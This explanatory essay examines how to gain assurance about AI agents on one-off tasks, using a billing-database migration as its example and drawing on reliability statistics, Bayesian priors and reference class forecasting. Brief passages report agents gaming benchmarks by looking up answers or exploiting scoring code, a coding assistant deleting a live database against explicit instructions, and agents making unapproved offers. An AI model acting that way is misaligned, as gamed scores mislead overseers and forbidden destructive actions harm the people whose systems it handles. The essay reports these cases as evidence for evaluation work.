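# Gaining assurance about AI agents on tasks that will never be repeated

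## What makes a task one-off and which evidence is then missing

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Much of the work that people give to agents recurs in nearly the same form, such as fixing bugs or handling refund requests. Other work happens only once, such as moving a company's billing records to a new system. A *one-off task* is a task that someone will do in earnest only once, in circumstances that no earlier task fully shared. Nobody has a record of an agent doing it, and no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) contains it. Whoever hands the task over still needs *assurance*, which is confidence that the work is or will be sound, based on evidence that others can inspect.

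### Agents and their track records

A language model on its own only produces text. Other software, called the *harness*, turns that text into work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as everything between a person and the model's provider that a multi-step agent needs to run. If the model writes a database query, the harness runs it and sends back the rows. The model then writes the next query, and so on. The harness also controls what the model sees, how the system recovers from failures and when the run may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). For this reason, *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work for others, counts the model and harness together as the agent.

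A score also depends on both the model and its harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of fifty programming tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. Counts this small are weak evidence for a sixfold difference, but they are reason enough to ask which harness was used before relying on a score.

One of the two usual ways people come to trust an agent is through its benchmark results. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), for example, agents attempt everyday tasks inside an organization, and the best agent, running the model Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2% of them on a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note with some regret in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success rates of this kind are still the dominant way to judge agents.

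The other way is to watch the system do the job repeatedly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Individual users also build up smaller records. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models and its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, presumably because they have seen enough runs to recognize what is unusual.

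### What a track record assumes

A track record covers past cases, but the client wants to know about the next one. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, complained that standard statistical procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore how past cases relate to the next. They used the probabilist Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability to connect them. Cases are *exchangeable* if their joint probability, p(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), stays the same whatever order the cases are in. A new case is exchangeable with the n old ones if this holds for all n + 1 together. If it does and n is large, the probability of success in the new case is the frequency of success in the old ones.

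Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, apply this assumption to surveys in which a language model answers in place of real people. For 33 earlier survey estimates, they know how far the simulated average was from the real one. If a new estimate is exchangeable with those, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 34, so (leaving ties aside) the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 34. This gives a margin of error for the new estimate even though nobody has collected real answers for it. Tan and Zrnic also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the new task departs from the old ones, but this helps only if we can tell how far it departs.

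Exchangeability expresses what somebody knows about the cases and is not a physical property of them. Fortini and Petrone (2024) take this view, following de Finetti, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*. A person drawing balls from an urn can learn from the draws because they judge that the order of the colours carries no information. Taxi rides differ in traffic and weather, but an analyst who knows nothing that sets the next ride apart can use the earlier rides as evidence about it. If the same cars then go to their first city with heavy snow, the analyst knows of a difference that may matter and can't simply treat the new rides like the earlier ones.

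Benchmarks depend on the same judgement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a statistical study of agent leaderboards, treats a benchmark's tasks as draws from the process its makers used to construct them. The score then also applies to further tasks from that process. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* states that this does not make the benchmark representative of all real-world uses.

Test results can be a poor guide to cases that differ from those tested. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses language models that reached 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. It traces 31 points of the gap to differences between the benchmark's tasks and the real ones, and the other 30 to a scoring rule that did not track the outcome people cared about. In a controlled experiment, *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) computed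 ranges meant to contain the true value about 95% of the time. They did so in 94.98% of cases for the kind of response the benchmark had measured, but in only 10.07% for a kind it had not. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 between the rankings that six agent benchmarks produced, so a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another.

### A billing database and one weekend

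Suppose a company wants an agent to move all the data in its twenty-year-old billing database to a new system over one weekend. The old system stops taking entries on Friday evening, and the new one must send out correct invoices on Monday morning. Engineers call this switch the *cut-over*, and its date is fixed.

Nobody else has this data, which holds two decades of entries, including those that clerks typed into the wrong field because the right one didn't exist. Some of the billing rules aren't in any manual. For example, customers who signed up before a certain year may get a discount recorded only in a few lines of code, whose author left long ago. Xu and colleagues call this *work openness*, the extent to which an agent must discover the relevant objects and rules during the work because nobody specified them beforehand.

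Yet much of the job is ordinary. The agent can query the old database in SQL, and the export files use common formats. The likely mistakes are also familiar, such as swapping the day and month or duplicating a payment. There is even some evidence about the mistakes agents make with money. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, in part on a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all of them. They also cite an incident in which the coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

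Under Lindley and Novick's definition, cases are exchangeable with respect to a particular quantity, so a task can be familiar in one respect and unique in another. The company can reasonably use the agent's past rate of malformed SQL queries to estimate how often it will write them this weekend, but has no comparable guide to whether the agent will find the forgotten discount.

More practice of the same sort would not supply the missing evidence. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit all the observations, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Suppose the agent has completed five hundred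 test migrations, all on databases whose rules were written down. That record fits both "can migrate databases" and "can migrate databases whose rules are written down", and another five hundred migrations like them would not help us tell which description is true.

Benchmarks can be made more like bespoke work. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), each task is an engagement with a single simulated customer. The agent can question the customer's staff and has to improve the customer's production system. The designers scripted the staff and fixed the scoring in advance to make scores reproducible, which let them compare 13 model configurations. The billing company can't script its job or repeat the same weekend. Good results on such a benchmark would still make the agent a better candidate for the billing job, which also involves finding out what a customer needs.

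### Able to do it, doing it, done

The company is worried about whether the agent can do the task, whether this run is going well, and whether the finished result is sound. Each of these needs different evidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where they ask agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after the work.

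Evidence of ability comes from other tasks, done before the weekend, and it can mislead even about those tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that reached correct outputs by looking up the benchmark's answers or exploiting the scoring code, and a score earned that way is not evidence of skill.

An agent that can do a task may still fail on a particular run. In *CoworkerBench* the best agent attempted 94 of the tasks three times. It solved 84.0% of them at least once, but only 50.0% every time. On 32 tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and on 16 of those a failing run included something the task prohibited, such as making an offer that nobody had approved. A company with only one weekend for a task gets one run, and that run could fail even if the agent is able to do the task.

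Evidence about whether the run is going well must therefore come from the run itself. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends using the *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool use and observations, because many failures are visible nowhere else. For example, an agent may misread its instructions in the first step and carry the error through dozens of later ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confidence score produced at the last step comes too late to guide the run. On Saturday afternoon the company could still stop the agent, correct a misunderstanding and start the import again.

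Even a smooth run can end in wrong invoices if nobody knew about the discount. Xu and colleagues distinguish an accepted call, a committed effect and a verified effect. In the billing case, the call is accepted when the new system acknowledges the import command, the effect is committed when the customer records are actually there, and it is verified when somebody has checked the amounts against what customers owe. Verification needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an observed result is correct. Huo and colleagues regard the lack of a clear oracle as an especially acute problem for agents, because the same request can have several acceptable results. The billing company may also have some customers for whom nobody can immediately say what the right invoice is.

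### Calibration and discrimination

Much of the evidence on these matters consists of probabilities, which can be good in two senses. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of the jobs that a forecaster gives an 80% chance of success, 80% should succeed. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures.

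In an invented example, six of ten migrations succeed and four fail. Three forecasters, Ann, Ben and Cleo, each state in advance the probability that each migration will succeed.

| Forecaster | Stated for the six successes | Stated for the four failures | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 every time | 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.8 four times, 0.4 twice | 0.8 once, 0.4 three times | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
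| Cleo | 0.9 every time | 0.8 every time | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

*Expected calibration error* groups predictions by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual share of successes, giving larger groups more weight. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

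Ann gives every job the same number, the *base rate*, which is the share of successes in the whole group. Her calibration is perfect, but this doesn't help a manager decide which of the ten jobs needs a person standing by. Ben is just as well calibrated, and he can partly separate the jobs. Four of the five he rates at 0.8 succeed, compared with two of the five he rates at 0.4. Cleo ranks every success above every failure, but anyone who trusted her 0.8 would have gone ahead with four jobs that all failed. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* describes a medical model with Cleo's fault, which predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two patients whose real risks are 70% and 10%.

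The billing company can start from Ann's 0.6, but it lacks evidence for raising or lowering that figure for its particular database. It also cannot test a forecaster on its own migration, because a single success or failure is compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. It has to look at how the forecaster did on other jobs and judge whether those forecasts are exchangeable with this one.

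Several kinds of evidence remain for a task without a record of its own. Probability theory limits what the company can conclude from a few trials or none. Earlier projects offer base rates if the company can decide which ones are comparable. The features of the task and the agent's stated confidence may also support a prediction. The client can fix acceptance tests in advance, a second agent or a person can review the work, and the work can go through the kind of staged checks and rehearsals that engineers use in commissioning a new plant. Published reports also describe other one-off projects and how people judged them.

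## What probability theory allows from few trials or none

Suppose the billing company has the agent rehearse the migration ten times on a copy of its database, and the invoices come out right every time. The simplest calculations of what this implies for the real weekend assume that every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. Both assumptions are doubtful for an agent, but even if they hold, the calculations support only limited conclusions.

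### The 3/n bound

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.26, ten clean trials would happen about 5% of the time, and a higher p would make them rarer. Statisticians therefore call 0.26 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after ten clean trials. For any other n, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, and the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications so far. They limited it to n above 30. For ten trials it gives 0.30, slightly higher than the 0.26 from the full equation.

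The company can use the same equation to find how many trials it would need. To show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, it needs the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.049, it needs 59 trials with no failures. For 99% reliability at the same confidence, it needs 299. If one trial fails, showing 95% reliability takes 93 trials instead of 59.

The 95% here describes the method. An agent that fails one time in twenty would succeed 59 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the agent's failure rate is below one in twenty, or that the next run will succeed. To calculate either probability, the company needs a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the trials.

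### Laplace's rule and the prior behind it

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known formula for the next trial. Suppose that beforehand every success rate s between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of n successes is then the average of sⁿ over all values of s, which is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 successes is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that a further success follows n successes:

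P(next trial succeeds) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten clean trials this is 11/12, or about 0.92. With no trials it is 1/2.

The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it puts half of the belief on agents that fail more often than they succeed. A company that believed this would hardly consider using an agent. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use to express ignorance, gives a 0.95 chance of success after the same ten trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examined a family of such priors and found that after ten clean trials the 95% limit on the failure rate could lie anywhere from almost 0 to 0.238. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the data contain no failures, but it would matter little if they contained many.

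Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old one caused 15 per 10,000. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, and the limit fell to 0.11%. Both calculations use the same patients, so the difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumed about a new drug that resembles an old one.

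### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic statement of the problem for software. It starts from a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

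Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore has an even chance of running another t₀ hours without failure. To have an even chance of running 10⁹ more hours without failure, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

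An assessor with a more favourable prior needs less testing, but the conclusion then comes mostly from the prior. In another of their examples, the software has run for 1,000 hours and the assessor wants an even chance that it will last a million. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, so the test adds only four percentage points.

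*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looks back at the earlier paper and stands by its argument. It says readers had wrongly credited that paper with setting fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computing had meanwhile made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the oracle more important. A new version of the paper, it says, would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, and on the probability that a piece of software contains no faults at all.

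### One use instead of a lifetime

The billing migration has to succeed only once, which is much easier than succeeding many times. An agent that fails one time in twenty has a 95% chance of completing one job but less than a 1% chance of completing a hundred in a row. After 18 trials without a failure, Laplace's rule gives a 95% chance of success on the next one.

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) used a short horizon to explain how regulators can reasonably certify an aircraft type after perhaps a thousand test flights, when the type may eventually make 10⁸ or 10⁹. Nobody can predict that many flights from a thousand, but the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. The billing company's horizon is even shorter,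 but it has no second period in which to use what it learned in the first.

With few trials, however, the probability of success depends mostly on the prior. With none, it is the average success rate under the prior. It therefore matters which priors someone could defend.

### Fault-free or not

Engineers do argue for the belief that a product has no faults. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) call a product fault-free if it has no fault that could cause the failures of concern in the intended use. A migration program that misspells a column heading in its log could therefore still be fault-free.

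Let q be the probability that the product is fault-free, and p its failure rate per use if it isn't. A fault-free product survives any number of uses. A faulty one survives n independent uses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

P(no failure in n uses) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

The result never falls below q, however large n becomes. This lower bound is why the formula is attractive for an aircraft type. For a single use, the other term matters too, because even a faulty product may work once without failing.

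If q = 0.7 and p = 0.2, the probability of success on one use is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. A fault-free product is certain to pass ten trials, and a faulty one passes them all with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If the product passes ten trials first, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is fault-free rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.107), or about 0.956. The probability of success on the next use is then 0.956 + 0.044 × 0.8, or about 0.99.

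| Number of future uses | P(no failure) before any trial | P(no failure) after ten clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.961 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.956 |

Nobody knows p, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest chance of success. A tiny p would hardly ever cause a failure, and a p close to 1 would have caused one during the trials, so the worst value lies in between. For q = 0.7 and ten clean trials, it is about 0.10, which gives a 98.7% chance of success on the next use. Guessing 0.2 therefore made little difference. The value of q matters more. With q = 0.2, the same worst-case calculation gives 93%. Without trials, in the worst case a faulty product always fails, so the chance of success is q itself, 70% or 20% in these examples.

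Treating all values of p as equally likely when the product is faulty makes confidence grow too fast once trials begin, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out. The assumption looks pessimistic because it implies that a faulty product fails half the time on average, but a few clean trials rule out products that fail that often. In the example with q = 0.7, this assumption puts the chance of failure on the next use at 0.3%, about a quarter of the worst-case figure of 1.3%.

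A single relevant failure invalidates the argument, because it shows that the product has a fault and so reduces q to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because in practice engineers withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after such a failure and look for the cause.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Searching for the worst p is a special case of *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates, and few experts can honestly supply one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend. The analyst considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, updates each on the trial results, and reports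 the least favourable answer.

Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses and says nothing more about its failure rate. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on one use is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about 0.0105. Almost all of this comes from the expert's 1% doubt. If the expert had claimed a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the result would still be just over 0.01. For a one-off task without trials, arguing for a lower failure rate therefore helps little unless the argument also reduces the doubt.

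Trials change this quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass any. After 50 trials without a failure, the worst-case probability in the same example is 0.00057. More testing can never bring it below 0.0005 unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues suspect that experts would find that easier to argue for than an extremely small failure rate, at least for simple systems. A proof or a thorough inspection can support the claim that a system may have no faults.

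Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of clean uses needed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean uses are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will go well. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the prior's probabilities that the failure rate lies in each of three ranges, then assumed the worst prior consistent with them. The number of clean uses needed rose to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where they drew the boundaries. They also stress that the worst prior depends on the claim. The worst prior for surviving the next 46 uses generally differs from the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate, so an assessor can't work out one cautious number and reuse it for another question.

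Winkler and colleagues object to all deliberate caution and want analysts to be candid instead. Their example is Casey, a newborn who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. A cautious analyst would assume the highest plausible rate of false alarms, 3/13,000, and conclude that Casey had a 1.8% chance of the disorder. With a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test, the chance was 5.3%, so the cautious assumption understated Casey's risk.

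This is a good objection when erring in either direction could do serious harm. If the billing company's old system is close to collapse, overestimating the risk of migration could lead the company to keep the more dangerous option. The worst case is still useful when the company only wants to know whether its evidence is strong enough to go ahead, because it shows how much a favourable forecast depends on the prior. For example, if the forecast is 99% under the company's preferred prior and 70% under another that it can't rule out, the difference comes from the choice of prior rather than from trials.

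### Trials that succeed or fail together

All of these figures depend on the trials being independent. Salako and Zhao showed in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that this assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they worked out the size of this effect using a model in which a failure on one trial can make failure on the next more or less likely.

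In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be entirely fault-free passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are certainly independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.000047. If the assessor gives just a 0.35% probability to outcomes tending to cluster, that limit rises to 0.1, about two thousand times higher. In the worst case, more clean tests can even reduce confidence. Under independence, a longer run of successes is harder to reconcile with any given failure rate. But if all the tests pass or fail together, a million successes are no more surprising than ten. A growing clean record therefore slowly shifts belief towards the possibility that the tests all pass or fail together. A few failures among the successes would rule that out, so Salako and Zhao find that an imperfect record can eventually support more confidence than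 a perfect one.

This apparent paradox arises because tests can all pass together even when the agent is unreliable. Salako and Zhao mention two possible reasons, test cases that happen to be easy and an oracle that misses failures. The ten rehearsals of the billing migration use the same model, instructions and data, and could have both problems. If the agent overlooks the forgotten discount and the people who check the invoices don't know about it either, all ten runs will pass despite producing wrong invoices.

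The earlier example shows how much assurance is lost when trials are not independent. Suppose q = 0.7 and p = 0.2 as before, but a faulty product now either passes all ten trials, with probability 0.8, or fails all ten, with probability 0.2. Its chance of failing the real job is still 0.2, independent of the trial results. Ten clean trials then provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance of success on the real job is 0.95 instead of 0.99.

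### What carries over to agents

A finished program can be fault-free, but it is hard to see how an agent could be, since the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, as happened in *CoworkerBench*. Salako and Zhao say that self-driving software can't be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent with free access to a company's database. With q at zero, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ and loses its floor. Ten clean trials then give the company something like Laplace's 92%, and only if the trials were independent.

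The company can recover part of the argument by dividing the work. The agent can write a migration program in advance, and the company can freeze that program and run it over the weekend, which gives q a definite meaning. If the program behaves identically on identical data, repeating a trial adds no information, but the company can test it on different customers. If it draws 59 customers at random and all their invoices are right, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all invoices are wrong. With 100,000 customers, that still allows for nearly 5,000 wrong invoices. A random sample of 3,000 with no errors would lower the limit to about 100. Yet if only 40 customers have the old discount, there is a 30% chance that a sample of that size contains none of them.

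Trials also count only if they come up as they would in real use. Bishop and colleagues make this an explicit condition, along with a perfect oracle. A copy of the billing company's own database comes close to meeting it, but a collection of other companies' databases may not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much evidence from one setting counts in another, using the example of a self-driving car that goes from winter to summer traffic. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds progressively less. Tests on other companies' databases would probably count for even less, because the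 billing company has no statistics on how its database compares with others. If the provider also updates the model in the meantime, both the system and its surroundings have changed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that case for later work.

The records may be too crude. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a safety monitor failed but don't distinguish a false alarm from a missed danger. They found that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A record of an agent's work that contains only "passed" and "failed" has the same defect, because it doesn't distinguish an incomplete import from a deleted table.

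Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for a defensible prior q: a series of similar products from the same organisation that turned out to be sound, or checks known from experience to catch a certain share of faults. Both depend on records of other projects and on someone's judgement that the new project is comparable to them. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are and reported in 1993 that none existed.

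## Judging a new project by the record of earlier ones

The billing company can look up how other migrations went without an agreed measure of similarity. But it still has to decide which projects to count, and its forecast may depend heavily on that choice.

### The reference class problem

A *reference class* is the group of past cases with which someone compares a new one. As the logician John Venn observed in 1866, every individual thing has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. Its prospects may look good in one class and poor in another. Suppose the company finds these invented records, in which success means correct data by the planned date:

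| Reference class | Projects | Successes | Base rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All database migrations | 400 | 320 | 80% | 76–84% |
| Migrations of systems over 15 years old | 60 | 33 | 55% | 42–68% |
| The company's own IT projects | 10 | 9 | 90% | 55–100% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That is a reason to prefer 55% to 80%, since the old systems are a subset of all the databases and age evidently matters. His advice doesn't help the company choose between 55% and 90%, because neither class contains the other. None of the company's ten projects replaced an old system, so the records don't show how well a careful company does with one. More records of both kinds would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rate applies.

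*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we class him as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian. Reichenbach thought the only way forward in such a case was to learn more about the overlap between the classes. Real records seldom show the overlap clearly, but these counts do. Since only ten people paid, the nine Scouts and two Canadians who paid must include someone who is both, so Alfred must have paid.

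Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty also affects accounts of probability based on logic, physical tendencies or personal belief, at least in the versions that offer real guidance. Philosophers have often treated it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The company then has one probability of success given an old system and another given its own staff, and the two don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one to act on.

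Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is easier when there are many predictions. If two models give different predictions for thousands of hospital patients, the hospital can check what happened to them and correct whichever model was wrong. But the billing company has two different rates for a single migration, and it will learn the outcome only after it has decided.

### Inside and outside views

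Many planners never choose a reference class. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished *singular* information, which concerns the case at hand, from *distributional* information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the plot is singular information and the usual sales of novels are distributional. They reported that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. They later called forecasting from the details of the case the *inside view* and forecasting from the record of similar cases the *outside view*.

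The inside view tends to make plans too optimistic, an error that Kahneman and Tversky named the *planning fallacy*. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but if ten are possible and each has an independent 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one will occur.

Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a lapse of his own from the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox had known this when he made his own estimate, yet it was as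 optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on, and the book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the method.

Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to discard what they knew about the case. They proposed moving an intuitive estimate towards the average of the reference class, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates predict outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category sell 4,000 on average, and the correlation between such predictions and actual sales is 0.6. The corrected estimate is

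4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

With a correlation of zero, the editor should predict 4,000. Under the usual statistical assumptions, even a correlation of 0.6 makes the range of likely sales only 20% narrower than the range for the whole category, which is less than most people expect. An editor can estimate the correlation from past predictions, but a company that has never forecast how an agent's migration would go would have to guess it.

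### Cost overruns and uplifts

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how British transport planners put the outside view into practice as *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, establishes how outcomes in that class were distributed, and then places the new project within that distribution. Flyvbjerg measures outcomes by *cost overrun*, the percentage by which the actual cost exceeded the estimate. Using a percentage lets the forecaster compare a short road with a long one.

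The planner uses this distribution to find an *uplift*, a percentage to add to the budget. Among 172 completed road projects, 80% had overruns of no more than 32%. A client who will accept a 20% risk of exceeding the budget therefore adds 32%, which raises the budget for a £100 million motorway to £132 million.

| Accepted risk of exceeding the budget | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
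| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

Flyvbjerg reports that the first practical use of these figures was a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism. The reviewer, the engineering firm Ove Arup, instead applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and arrived at £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The firm considered even these estimates low, because the uplifts are meant for projects with a finished business case and the tram plan hadn't reached that stage.

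Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level only for funders who can accept a high risk or who have many projects, so that savings on some can pay for overruns on others. For a stand-alone project with no further money, he recommends the 80% level or higher. The billing migration has a similar limit on its time, since the weekend allows perhaps 60 hours. If migrations overran their planned hours as roads overrun their budgets, the company would need to plan for no more than 45 hours of work to have an 80% chance of finishing in time.

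Roads are a poor reference class for databases, but the same guidance was little help with IT projects. It gave an uplift for them of anywhere from 10% to 200%, with no distribution to support that range.

### Projects that feel unique

The billing company might reply that nobody has ever migrated this database, so no class of earlier projects applies. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) define the bias as the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as more singular than they are. They approached 365 organisations, of which 34 had suitable records and agreed to share them, and interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects. Each leader rated the project from one to ten on how unique it was, and therefore how hard to compare with others.

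Among the 167 projects with cost data, each additional point on this scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) at 1% for projects at the bottom of the scale and 37% for those at the top, although their published coefficients give about 30% for the top. They found no significant relationship between the scale and delays (108 projects) or benefits (38 projects).

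Of the 23 projects that leaders rated nine or ten, 18 replaced complex old systems, as the billing company wants to do. For each of the 23, the researchers found a project of similar scope that had started at the same time or earlier. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody has done such a thing before. It is weaker evidence on whether a project differs from earlier ones in some way that matters, because the comparison used short descriptions of scope, which would not include details like the forgotten discount.

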